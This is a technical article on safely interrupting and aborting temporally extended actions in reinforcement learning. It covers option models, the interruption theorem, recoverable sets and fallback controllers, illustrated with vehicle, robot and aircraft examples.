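# Safe interruption and abort of temporally extended actions

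## Temporally extended actions and the states they pass through

A temporally extended action, such as picking up a cup or driving through a gate, runs for many time steps after an agent chooses it. Stopping one partway differs from never starting it because stopping leaves the world in an intermediate state, with the cup in mid-air or the vehicle at speed. Safe interruption means ending the action at such a moment without causing the harm that the interruption was supposed to prevent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, provides a standard mathematical description of extended actions. Control engineering provides a theory of the states from which a controller can still rescue a system.

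### Options

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each discrete time step, the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards. Every action in an MDP lasts exactly one step, so opening a door must be represented as a long sequence of small movements.

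Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, formalised temporally extended actions as options. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes options as the most widely used formalism for such actions. An option has three parts. Its initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start it. Its policy π selects the individual steps while it runs. Its termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In an option for opening a door, the initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open.

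The agent starts the option in a state in I and takes an action according to π. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, where the option either ends, with the probability that β assigns to that state, or continues with another action from π. A rule such as "give up after thirty seconds" depends on how long the option has been running, which the current state may not show, so Sutton and colleagues also allow policies and termination conditions that depend on the whole history since the option began.

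The option keeps control until β ends it. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this scheme call-and-return, by analogy with a subroutine in a computer program. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), the active option's policy likewise supplies the primitive action at every time step until termination.

A termination condition can end an option when its policy no longer works, as well as when it succeeds. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot that docks with its battery charger using a policy that works only while the charger is in sight. The designer can set β to 1 both when the robot has docked and when it has lost sight of the charger, so that the option ends in either case. But termination does not establish that the robot has stopped somewhere harmless. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*,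 a dissertation on verifiable robots, points out that termination by itself cannot establish the intended effect either, because a skill may stop when it succeeds, runs out of time or fails.

Interrupting an option means ending it before its own termination condition would. The original purpose was to increase reward, since an agent can gain by dropping an option when a better one becomes available. An abort is an interruption made for safety, and some other behavior must follow it.

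### What the option-level model leaves out

To plan with options, an agent needs to predict what each one will do. Sutton and colleagues give it an option-level model with two components. One is the expected reward: for an option o started in state s, the discounted sum of all the rewards collected until the option ends, averaged over the ways the run might go. The other is a discounted distribution over end states:

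p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o ends in s′ after exactly k steps)

The sum runs over all possible durations k, so each entry combines the likelihood of ending in a state and the delay before it into one number. Suppose an option always ends in the same state, half the time after 3 steps and half the time after 5, and γ is 0.9. The entry for that state is then 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.590, or about 0.66.

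This compression makes planning with options fast. Sutton and colleagues tested it on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of the hallways leading out. When the goal was itself a hallway, two rounds of planning were enough to find a complete and optimal policy. After two rounds with single-step actions, most of the grid still had no useful value. The models were also small. For each starting cell, a model needed entries for little more than the two adjacent hallways, because the option could end only there.

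The option's model has no entries for the cells in the middle of the room. If moves were deterministic and rewards zero, two policies that crossed the room by different routes of the same length would have the same model, even if one route ran along the edge of an open stairwell. Planning methods of this type treat options as what Sutton and colleagues call "opaque indivisible units", which is adequate for predicting reward. It is inadequate for safety because it omits the states along the way, and a vehicle must avoid collisions throughout its route. Quartey makes the same point about goals. A goal that mentions only the final state cannot express the requirement to reach the sofa while staying out of some region.

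Adding a penalty to the reward for every dangerous state would not fully repair this, because the option's expected reward includes the penalty only as part of an average. Ignoring discounting, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10 lowers the expected reward as much as a certain penalty of 1, and the expected reward doesn't show where on the route the danger is.

*Universal Option Models* (Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2014) proposes a richer model that is independent of any reward function and from which an agent can build the usual model once it has a reward function. A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the paper as extending discounted occupancy functions to options. An occupancy function gives the total discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each state, so it covers intermediate states but does not preserve the order of visits or distinguish one run from another. *Temporally Abstract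 Partial Models* (2021) comes closer to what safety needs because it defines an option's intended result, or intent, as a probability distribution over whole trajectories, but it adds that most useful intents would in practice concern the endpoint.

The most direct remedy is to model safety as a separate quantity. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which is safe at that moment, but then has too little room to stop when the light turns red. They multiply the probabilities that each step in a run of the option is safe, then average the product over all possible runs. If the safety of each step is independent of the others once the trajectory is fixed, this average is the probability that the entire option completes safely. An option of twenty steps, each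 99% safe, has about an 82% chance of completing safely.

The agent can learn this number without a model of the environment because the number can be computed recursively. If an option ends after the next step, its safety from state s is the safety of that step. Otherwise, it is the safety of that step multiplied by the safety of the remainder. Ascari and colleagues used the learned estimates to make unsafe options less likely to be chosen in a simulated city grid. On a map where the agent was forced to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, a crude stand-in for inertia, their method led to 98% fewer safety violations than a shield that judged one step at a time. The reduction was 75% when the agent had to learn the safety estimates while learning the task. The setting was forgiving, with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, but the comparison suggests that considering an option's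 whole run helps a good deal when a system cannot stop at once.

Even so, the quantity describes an option that runs to its end. It doesn't cover what happens if someone stops the option halfway, and the example of a vehicle approaching a gate shows the difference.

### The vehicle and the gate

A vehicle stands at rest 18 m before an open gate. Its acceleration can take any value between −1 and +1 m/s². Two numbers describe its state: the distance d left to the gate and the speed v towards it. The option "drive through the gate" may start from this position, its policy is full acceleration, and it terminates when the vehicle reaches the line of the gate. (The vehicle is a point, so reaching the line counts as passing through.)

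After t seconds of full acceleration the vehicle moves at t m/s and has covered t²/2 metres, so it reaches the gate after 6 seconds, at 6 m/s. Each step lasts one second, the discount factor is 0.9, and getting through the gate earns a reward of 1. The option-level model from the starting state describes those six seconds only by an expected reward of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a single end state, "at the gate, moving at 6 m/s", with weight 0.9⁶, about 0.53.

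Now suppose that the gate may swing shut during the approach. The vehicle then has to brake, and braking takes room. From speed v, at the full −1 m/s², it needs v seconds to come to rest. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so its stopping distance is

v × v/2 = v²/2.

The vehicle stops within 2 m at 2 m/s, but it needs 8 m at 4 m/s and the entire 18 m at 6 m/s.

Two different sets of states are both called "safe", which causes a good deal of confusion. The constraint set contains the states that violate no safety requirement at this moment. If we treat the gate as a wall, these are all the states in which the vehicle has not hit it, whatever its speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on systems that override a controller when it is about to do something dangerous, gives the extreme case of a car two feet from a wall and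 moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is certain to crash.

The recoverable set contains the states from which a given fallback keeps the system inside the constraint set for all later time. A fallback is the controller or plan that takes over after an abort, here full braking followed by standing still. For the vehicle, recovery requires that the stopping distance fit into the distance left:

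v²/2 ≤ d, or equivalently v ≤ √(2d).

At 8 m from the gate, the highest recoverable speed is √16, or 4 m/s. The option exceeds this limit, because by then the vehicle has accelerated over 10 m and is moving at √20, or about 4.5 m/s. Its stopping distance is 10 m, so if the gate shuts at that moment and the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it still hits the gate at 2 m/s. The vehicle passed its point of no return, the last moment at which the fallback still works, earlier in the run.

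The measure that Ascari and colleagues use would not reveal this. If the gate has the same small chance of shutting in every second, the probability of getting through safely rises as the vehicle approaches, because less time remains for the gate to shut. By then the vehicle can no longer stop, so an option can be impossible to abort safely even when it is very likely to finish safely.

### Fallbacks and the states they can reach

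The recoverable set depends on the fallback. If the fallback brakes at only 0.5 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, the stopping distance is v² instead of v²/2, and the highest recoverable speed at 8 m drops from 4 m/s to about 2.8 m/s. This fallback cannot stop a vehicle travelling at 3.5 m/s within that distance, though a controller that brakes harder could.

The viability kernel does not depend on one particular controller. It contains every state from which at least one admissible controller, meaning one that respects the physical limits on its commands, can keep the system inside the constraint set. It is the largest recoverable set that any fallback could have. Hobbs and colleagues compute it for a car driving at a wall with the same limits on acceleration, and their boundary is again v = √(2d). Full braking therefore achieves the whole viability kernel in the gate example, though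 a fallback is not guaranteed to do so in general. Hobbs and colleagues note that for complex systems with many state variables, the sets that engineers manage to compute may be much smaller than the largest possible set.

A fallback must stay safe for all later time, but nobody can simulate it forever. Abort states remove the need to. An abort state is one in which the system can remain safely for as long as needed, and engineers call a set of them a backup set. If the fallback stays inside the constraint set until it reaches an abort state in finite time, and a known controller can hold the system there, then the fallback is safe for all later time. The vehicle is in an abort state whenever it is standing still in front of the gate.

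Some systems cannot abort by standing still. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, so its abort states may form a circle on which it can loiter, and a spacecraft may use a safe orbit. Rest is also not always secure. Hobbs and colleagues warn that many such sets of states have no volume, so the slightest disturbance pushes the system out of them. They recommend showing that the backup controller pulls the system back.

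Safe abort requires something of options that their definition does not include. When an agent runs two options in sequence, the first has to end in a state where the second may start, but its intermediate states don't affect whether the second can start. An abort replaces the second option with a fallback, which may have to start from whatever state the first option has reached. The fallback's initiation set should therefore be its recoverable set, and every state in which an abort might occur must lie inside it.

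A monitor is the component that tracks execution, determines when to abort, and triggers the interruption. Its design depends on what must happen when it interrupts an option so that control passes cleanly to the fallback, and on whether a safe recovery exists at every point where it might interrupt.

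## Interrupting an option to gain reward

An agent that plans with options follows each one until it ends. But the values it computes while planning also let it check at every step whether continuing is still the best choice. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that interrupts an option when continuing is no longer best never does worse on average than one that always finishes its options. The theorem is about expected reward, so what it implies about safety depends on what that reward includes.

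### The interruption theorem

Let μ be a policy over options. Whenever an option ends, μ gives the probability of choosing each option that can start in the current state. V(s) is the expected discounted reward when μ is about to choose in state s. Q(h, o) is the expected discounted reward when option o, having run through history h, continues until its termination condition ends it, and μ chooses from then on. If h ends in state s, Q(h, o) is the value of continuing and V(s) is the value of stopping to choose again.

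The interruption rule ends o in any history where Q(h, o) < V(s). It leaves the policies inside the options and the probabilities in μ unchanged. If μ′ is the resulting behaviour, the theorem states that

V^μ′(s) ≥ V^μ(s) for every state s,

and that the inequality is strict for any starting state from which μ′ has some chance of reaching an interruption. The agent may also decline to interrupt where the rule would allow it.

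The proof starts by changing a single option. Suppose that the agent runs one modified option from s and then returns to μ and the original options for good. Compare this with following μ throughout. In runs without an interruption, the two are identical. In the other runs, they are identical until the first interrupted history h, which ends in some state s′ after k steps. Stopping there is worth V(s′). The original option would have ended there anyway with probability β(h), which is also worth V(s′), and would otherwise have continued, which is worth Q(h, o). The modified option is therefore ahead by

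γᵏ × (1 − β(h)) × (V(s′) − Q(h, o)).

The expected gain from interrupting an option is never negative, because the rule interrupts only where V(s′) is larger than the value of continuing. Suppose that 40% of runs reach an interruption after 3 steps, that stopping there is worth 6 and continuing is worth 5, and that the original option never ends there by itself. With γ = 0.9, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.9³ × (6 − 5), or about 0.29.

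The rest of the proof repeats this step. From any state, including the one where a modified option ends, running one modified option and then following μ is at least as good as following μ throughout. The agent can therefore run a second modified option before switching back to μ, then a third, and so on, without lowering its expected return. Every option takes at least one step, so as the number of modified options grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of rewards earned after the switch back to μ towards zero. In the limit, the agent follows μ′ throughout.

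The same argument covers a switch to an option that μ would not have chosen, as long as that option is worth more than continuing. *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, a shorter paper on the theorem by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, notes this in a footnote.

The check takes little computation because the agent only compares values it already has. The agent can check at every step and always move to the option with the highest value, so it never commits to an option for more than one step. Options are still useful in that case because they speed up the planning that produces the values.

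### What interruption gained in tests

In the first demonstration by Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses a plane in steps of length 0.01. It has seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark, can start only within a certain distance of it, and ends on arrival. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the best plan takes the fewest steps. Without interruption, the best plan goes from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and takes 474 steps. An agent that could choose every step freely would need at least 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 excess steps without any new planning.

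The shortcuts cross ground that the original route did not. If a designer had checked for obstacles only along the lines between the landmarks, the check would not cover the shortcuts.

In the second demonstration, a mass with inertia must move along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1. Another brings it to rest at 2, but can start only once the mass is past 0.5. Both apply a force proportional to the distance left, so the push fades near the target, and both end only when position and velocity are within 0.0001 of their targets. If each option runs to its end, the mass settles at 1 before moving on, and the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption, the second option takes over while the mass is still moving, which shortens the trip to 121 steps.

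The stop at position 1 wastes time in this task, but it is also an abort state, where the system could have waited if something had blocked the way ahead. Interruption removes this stop. The reward counted only time, so the loss did not affect the values.

Sutton and colleagues also tested interruption on a simulated plane with limited fuel. The plane earns rewards for observing sites under clear skies, while the weather at each site changes at random. If it runs out of fuel before returning to base, it crashes and receives a reward of −100. Planning with single movements would involve about 24.3 billion combinations of states and actions. Using options that fly the plane to a site or back to base reduced this number to 874,800. Over 100 simulated missions, interrupting options earned clearly more on average than following each option to completion. Following options to completion still earned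 more than a planner that searched for the best tour as if the weather would stay fixed, and searched again after each change.

These averages count a crash only as a reward of −100, and the paper reports no crash rate. The extra reward could have come with fewer crashes, or with more crashes offset by additional observations.

### Learned and regularised termination

Applying the rule once changes the options, which changes their values and may make further interruptions worthwhile. *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2014) therefore alternates between planning and interruption until the values stop changing. Each round revises the original options rather than the latest versions, which keeps the process from getting stuck on an early mistake. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that it converges to a global optimum, but only among the behaviours available by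 changing when the given options end while keeping the policies inside them fixed.

In one test, the options were bus routes running north, south, east and west across a grid of city blocks. The routes never ended, so no combination of them could take a passenger to a new shopping centre. The algorithm made the journey possible by finding places to end them. In another version of the task, a single round of interruption produced a poor solution, and further rounds improved it.

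Repeated interruption tends to break long options into short ones, which slows planning down. To counter this, Mankowitz and colleagues require a minimum gain before an option may end early:

Q(h, o) < V(s) − ρ(t).

The margin ρ(t) stays the same or shrinks the longer the option runs. It applies only where the previous version of the option did not stop, because otherwise the algorithm could alternate between two sets of options forever. With the margin, the algorithm is proven to converge only to a local optimum, a solution it no longer improves even though a better one may exist. In a task about when to restock a warehouse, larger margins produced longer options and lower reward.

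A margin prevents switching for trivial gains, but it applies equally to switching into danger and switching out of it. If leaving a dangerous option is worth 0.5 more than staying with it, a margin of 1 keeps the agent in that option.

In 2010, Comanici and Precup had instead learned termination conditions by gradient ascent, which adjusts a condition's parameters in small steps in the direction that increases expected reward. Mankowitz and colleagues note that this method finds only a local optimum and needs additional variables in the state. A learned condition may also end an option with a probability between 0 and 1. This is harmless when the aim is to save a few steps, but an abort condition that fires with probability 0.9 at a check lets one run in ten continue.

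Discounting suits tasks in which early rewards matter more. For tasks that go on indefinitely, *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends the theorem to the long-run average reward per step. It shows that the interrupted policy never has a lower average. It also claims that the average is strictly higher if, from some state, there is any chance of an interruption. This second claim is too strong as stated, because the interruption has to keep recurring for the average to rise. If an agent interrupts an option once, shortly after starting, and never returns to that part of the environment, it may avoid a loss there, but a single loss has no effect on an average over unlimited time.

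Wan and colleagues tested the rule in a version of the four-room grid where the agent repeatedly travelled to a goal that was not in a hallway, using only options that led to hallways. With interruption, the agent could head for a hallway along a route that passed close to the goal and leave the option at a useful point. Over 30 runs, its average reward was higher than without interruption.

### When a higher value brings a higher risk

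Suppose that an agent is partway through an option and that continuing is certain to yield 10 with no risk of an accident. Switching to another option yields 12 with probability 0.95 and leads to an accident, valued at −5, with probability 0.05. The expected value of switching is

0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−5) = 11.4 − 0.25 = 11.15.

This is more than 10, so the rule interrupts the option. Expected reward rises by 1.15, consistent with the theorem, but accident risk rises from 0 to 5%. Over a thousand such decisions, the agent gains about 1,150 in reward and causes about 50 accidents.

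The penalty for an accident in this reward function is arguably too low, but the designer can't use the theorem to choose a better one. The theorem holds for every reward function, including one that gives accidents no weight.

A higher average also does not limit how bad the worst outcome can be. In the example, the worst outcome falls from 10 to −5. The theorem compares averages over all possible runs, so it does not guarantee the result of any particular run.

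The theorem also assumes that the values are correct at every history where the agent interrupts. If each estimate is off by at most ε, an estimated advantage of more than 2ε guarantees that stopping is better, but learned estimates rarely come with such a bound. Frequent checking increases the risk because an error at any check can trigger a switch. If errors are independent and each check has a 1% chance of causing a mistaken switch, the chance of at least one mistaken switch in 100 checks is about 63%.

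Sutton and colleagues report a more encouraging result from preliminary experiments on the flight task, where interruption based on a crudely learned Q performed almost as well as interruption based on exact values. But an estimate can be good enough for average reward and still miss a rare accident. If the agent in the example had tried the switch 20 times, it would have had a 36% chance of seeing no accident (0.95²⁰), in which case it would have valued the switch at 12.

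The replacement option must also be able to start where the current one stops. In the task with the moving mass, the agent cannot interrupt before position 0.5 because the second option cannot start there. Wan and colleagues let every option start in every state to simplify their presentation, but many physical systems don't allow this. Even a correct initiation set may establish only that the agent is permitted to start an option in a given state, not that the option will succeed.

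### Separate limits on risk

The simplest fix is to raise the penalty. In the example, the agent stops preferring to switch once the accident is valued below −28, because 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 28 = 10, the value of continuing. At −100, the penalty for a crash in the flight task, switching is worth only 6.4 and the agent continues. But it would still switch for the same reward if the accident probability were below 2/112, or about 1.8%. With any finite penalty, the agent will accept some risk of an accident if the reward is large enough.

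Another approach is to measure harm separately, as a cost, and find the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost does not exceed a limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose the limit in the example is a 1% chance of an accident. The best policy then switches with probability 0.2 in each run, which gives an overall accident risk of 0.2 × 5% = 1% and an expected reward of 10.23. The limit holds on average, but each run in which the agent switches still carries the full 5% risk.

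A common way to solve such problems is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiplier until the policy meets the limit. In the example, the right multiplier is 23, which brings the total penalty for an accident to 28 and leaves the agent indifferent between switching and continuing. The method therefore still uses a penalty, but derives its size from a stated limit on risk. The limit applies to the finished policy, and the agent may exceed it while learning.

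A stricter method builds safety into the interruption rule. Let C(h, o) be the probability of an accident if the current option runs to its end and μ chooses from then on, and let C(s) be the probability if the agent stops now and lets μ choose. The agent interrupts only if both

Q(h, o) < V(s) and C(s) ≤ C(h, o).

The original theorem allows the agent to decline an interruption, so its reward guarantee still holds. The same proof works for accident probabilities, with the inequality reversed. Each permitted interruption leaves the risk the same or lower, and applying this argument repeatedly extends the result to the whole policy. From every starting state, the new behaviour therefore earns at least as much as μ on average and is no more likely to cause an accident. In the example, interrupting would raise C from 0 to 0.05, so the agent continues the option.

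This guarantee is relative to the original policy. If μ has a 20% chance of causing an accident, the rule ensures only that the new policy's chance is no higher than 20%. Requiring a gain in reward also blocks some interruptions that would improve safety. For example, if the agent is already running the risky option, worth 11.15, and could switch to the safe one, worth 10, the combined rule makes it continue the risky option.

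An abort rule must be able to give up reward, so the designer can drop the condition on Q and interrupt whenever switching lowers the accident probability. The agent would then give up 1.15 in expected reward to remove the 5% risk. Applied strictly, this rule would stop almost every useful action, because moving is nearly always at least slightly riskier than standing still.

A budget allows some risk while limiting the total. Checking each switch separately isn't enough, because with a limit of 6% per switch, an agent could take a 5% risk, avoid an accident, and then take another 5% risk. Its total accident probability would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The agent should instead record the increase in accident probability, C(s) − C(h, o), at every switch and refuse any switch that would take the sum over its limit. The overall accident probability equals the probability under the original plan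 plus the expected sum of these changes. If the original plan is free of risk and the increases in any run may total at most 6 percentage points, the overall probability cannot exceed 6%. An option's history leaves out switches made before that option started, so the designer has to add the remaining budget to the state.

All these rules require an estimate of C. The method of Ascari and colleagues provides part of it by estimating the probability that an option completes safely, and its recursive calculation also applies to states in the middle of an option. The estimate would have to be extended to the options that follow. C should not be discounted, because with a discount factor of 0.9, an accident 50 steps away would count only about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. The guarantees hold for the true probabilities, so the rules can still allow a dangerous switch if the risk is underestimated.

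Even correct accident probabilities don't ensure that an interruption comes in time. With 8 m left, the vehicle in the gate example is past its point of no return. If the gate shuts then, a collision is certain whether the vehicle brakes or not, so a rule that compares only accident probabilities gives no reason to brake. A penalty that depends on impact speed would favour braking, because braking lowers that speed from 6 m/s to 2 m/s.

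## What an abort does: preemption, hand-over and resumption

The interruption theorem assumes that switching is instantaneous, so one option ends and the next starts in the same state. A physical system keeps moving while its monitor reacts, so the fallback takes over in a later state than the one that triggered the alarm. An abort is therefore a sequence of events, and a planner has to predict the state in which it ends.

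### The monitored option

We attach a monitor and a fallback to an option with initiation set I, policy π and termination condition β. The monitor m maps the history since the option began to 1 (trip) or 0 (no trip). The fallback is also an option, with initiation set I_f, policy π_f and a termination condition β_f that is usually 1 in abort states and 0 elsewhere.

The combination, called a monitored option, may start in any state in I where the monitor does not trip immediately. Until the monitor trips, π selects the steps and β can end the option. After it trips, π_f selects the steps and only β_f can end the option. If the monitor trips in a state where β would also end the option, the trip takes precedence, so an option never counts as complete while an alarm is active.

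The result has an initiation set, a rule for selecting steps and a rule for ending, so it is also an option. The two rules depend on whether the monitor has tripped, which the current state may not show. For example, an arm holding a cup above a table may be lifting it or, after an alarm, putting it down. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) calls options whose rules depend on history in this way semi-Markov. That history begins when the option starts, so if an alarm depends on a sensor fault from before then, the designer has to record the fault in the state.

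One bit of memory, z, is often enough. It is 0 until the monitor trips and 1 afterwards. If the monitor and both policies otherwise need only the current state, adding z to that state removes the dependence on history. This helps the planner, because, as *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) notes, recursive equations then give the option's model. *The Termination Critic* (2019) writes out such an equation for the distribution of end states, and it is easy to split by kind of ending. Let C(x | s) be the discounted weight of completing in state x after starting in s, and A(x | s) the weight of aborting and coming to rest in x:

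C(x | s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s) (1 − m(s′)) [β(s′) 1{s′ = x} + (1 − β(s′)) C(x | s′)]

A(x | s) = γ Σ p(s′ | s) [m(s′) F(x | s′) + (1 − m(s′)) (1 − β(s′)) A(x | s′)]

The sums run over the possible next states s′ under π. The term 1{s′ = x} is 1 if s′ is x and 0 otherwise, and F is the fallback's own model. Adding C and A gives the usual option-level model.

Suppose the gate has a 10% chance of shutting 2 seconds into the approach and otherwise stays open. If it shuts, the vehicle brakes from 2 m/s and stops 14 m before the gate, 4 seconds after it started. With γ = 0.9, completion has weight 0.9 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.48, and the abort has weight 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066. The abort has a probability of 10% but makes up 12% of the total weight, because it ends sooner and is therefore discounted less. A designer who wants to limit how often aborts occur should set γ to 1, which turns the weights into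 probabilities.

The planner also needs a record that an abort happened. Klissarov and colleagues explain that planning with options keeps the convergence guarantees of ordinary planning because the state in which each option starts contains everything needed to predict what follows. An abort can break this condition. For example, if the state records only position and speed when a vehicle has stopped in front of a shut gate, the planner chooses "drive through the gate" again and triggers the same alarm. The state has to include the fact that the gate is shut, or at least that the last attempt ended in an abort.

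### One abort from alarm to resumption

Suppose the gate shuts just before the 4-second mark and the monitor, which checks once a second, trips at 4 seconds. The vehicle is moving at 4 m/s and is 10 m from the gate. It needs 8 m to stop, so a fallback that braked at once would stop it 2 m short.

The alarm must first take control away from the option, a step engineers call preemption. Detecting the danger doesn't guarantee preemption. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on supervising self-driving software in simulation, describes a drive in which animals crossed the road. A monitor based on safe-distance rules requested braking, but the software replaced the driving policy's trajectory only with higher-scoring proposals, and the braking proposal didn't score high enough. Later braking did not prevent collisions.

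Even an alarm with full authority takes effect late. Suppose the software needs half a second to confirm the alarm and switch controllers, during which the last command, full acceleration, stays in force. The vehicle is in the recoverable set when the monitor trips but leaves it before the fallback takes over. At the handover, at 4.5 seconds, the vehicle is moving at 4.5 m/s with 7.9 m left and needs 10.1 m to stop, so it hits the gate at about 2.1 m/s.

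The hand-over condition therefore applies to the later state. Let x be the state at the alarm, u the command still in force and δ the delay, and let Φ(x, u, δ) be the state that results. A safe hand-over requires

Φ(x, u, δ) ∈ I_f,

where I_f contains only states from which the fallback can recover. The system must also stay inside the constraint set during the delay. If the delay varies or disturbances act on the system, the condition must hold for every state that could result.

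The command being executed during the delay can matter as much as the delay's length. If the vehicle had switched to zero acceleration as soon as the monitor tripped, it would have coasted 2 m and reached the hand-over at 4 m/s with 8 m left, which is just enough distance for full braking to stop it.

The fallback needs accurate information as well as control. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovers the aircraft by rolling its wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it rescued a jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student pilot had lost consciousness. With a faulty navigation system, the same manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore forbid an automatic recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. They also forbid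 one during aerial refuelling, when the monitor may correctly detect danger but have no fallback to start.

A fallback needs information about the task as well as the motion. If it moves an arm away from a table, for example, it must account for whether the gripper is holding a mug. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robotic systems, uses a mug to show that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. The task record in its example distinguishes an attempted grasp from a confirmed one. If the option stores this record in memory that the fallback cannot read, the fallback may open the gripper over the floor and drop the mug.

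The fallback then runs until the system reaches an abort state, where there is time to decide what to do next. The planner can resume the option, letting its policy continue from the current state, or restart it if its initiation set allows. The gate option may start only at rest 18 m from the gate, so a vehicle that has stopped 14 m away can resume when the gate opens but would have to back up to restart. The planner can also choose a different option, or end the task and call a person.

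None of these choices undoes what has already happened. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a supervisory layer that can interrupt a robot, roll back its execution or let a person take over. They point out that physical systems need structured recovery because some outcomes, such as a dropped object, are irreversible. Their trials were run entirely in simulation, where dropping an object does no damage. When conditions drifted in these trials, the layer reduced the rate at which robots continued unsafely from 100% to 22%, and about 91% of recoveries succeeded.

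Retrying a failed action helps only if something has changed since the last attempt. In one drive in *AutoAgent0*, a vehicle blocked the road and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, chose the recovery manoeuvres. With Opus 5, the car failed to pass on the right but succeeded after reversing, which put it in a state from which the manoeuvre could work. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the car switched between creeping forward and swerving while the model kept misjudging the blocking vehicle's motion, and the drive ended with a collision and a timeout.

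### Policies that act in chunks

Some learned policies use a single observation to produce a chunk, which is a fixed sequence of commands that the robot carries out before the policy's next decision. A chunk is a small option inside the larger one. Its policy does not use new observations, and it terminates after a set number of steps.

The end of a chunk is the natural place to stop because the planned actions are complete and the robot is in the kind of state from which the policy normally chooses its next actions. In the middle of a chunk, the gripper may be half closed around an object, and the policy may never have chosen an action from that state. But waiting for the end of the chunk can lengthen the delay by up to one full chunk. If the gate policy issues one second of full acceleration at a time and the monitor trips just after a chunk begins at 4 seconds, the vehicle reaches the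 end of the chunk at 5 m/s with 5.5 m left. It needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the gate at 3.7 m/s.

The alternative is to cut the chunk short by discarding the commands the robot has not yet executed. The monitor then needs access to the command queue, below the level of the policy. The fallback must be able to start from states in the middle of a chunk, so testing it only at chunk boundaries is not enough. Before the option resumes, the policy also needs to receive information about how much of the chunk the robot executed.

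Robots often compute the next chunk while they carry out the current one, so that they don't have to wait for a large model. Gao and colleagues note that this requires a rule for when new observations should replace an earlier sequence. An abort also needs such a rule, because a chunk that the policy began computing before the alarm may arrive after the fallback has taken over, and the robot must discard it.

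### Where a system can wait

Halting a system does not always put it in an abort state. An arm that stops with a load in the air still needs power and a firm grip to hold it. If the emergency stop cuts power to the gripper, the load falls. The abort state may then be "load on the table", and the fallback has to include lowering the load.

A car that stops in a live traffic lane stays safe only if the drivers behind it brake in time, so whether its position counts as an abort state depends on the traffic. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable for a minute on an empty road, but on a motorway the fallback may have to take the car to the hard shoulder.

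A ground vehicle stopped in a protected place can usually stay there without using anything up. A fixed-wing aircraft has to wait on a loiter circle, which burns fuel, so it can wait only for a limited time and needs enough fuel left to land. Hobbs and colleagues mention research on backup sets that a system can occupy only temporarily. With such a set, the guarantee covers a finite time, and the designer needs a further plan for when that time runs out.

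A spacecraft in a safe orbit keeps moving relative to its target but needs almost no thrust to stay in that orbit. Hobbs and colleagues consider a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from a target in a circular orbit. In their simplified model, the spacecraft needs no thrust to stay at a fixed point ahead of or behind the target, or to drift around it on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the minimum distance is 0.5 km, an ellipse 1 km wide and 2 km long keeps the spacecraft far enough away indefinitely. A fallback that can use both kinds of abort state can send the spacecraft to whichever is easier to reach.

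### When the fallback gives control back

After an alarm, unlatched switching returns control to the option as soon as the condition that caused the alarm clears. Latched switching leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. The release might require following the fallback for a fixed time, reaching a particular configuration, or getting an operator's approval. A latched system has to store whether an abort is in progress, and the monitored option uses the bit z for this.

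The gate example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the gate shuts at 4 seconds and stays shut, and switching takes no time. At each one-second check, an unlatched system lets the option continue if the vehicle could still stop after another second of full acceleration. Otherwise, the fallback brakes. The vehicle brakes for 4 seconds and comes to rest 2 m from the gate.

The check now passes again, because another second of acceleration would leave the vehicle moving at 1 m/s, 1.5 m from the gate. The option accelerates, the next check fails, the fallback brakes, and the vehicle stops 1 m from the gate. After one more round it stops at the gate. It has avoided a crash, but it has lurched towards a closed gate, alternating between full acceleration and full braking.

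Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering". Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, disrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. A latched system that releases only when the gate is open would avoid chattering by waiting at the 2 m mark.

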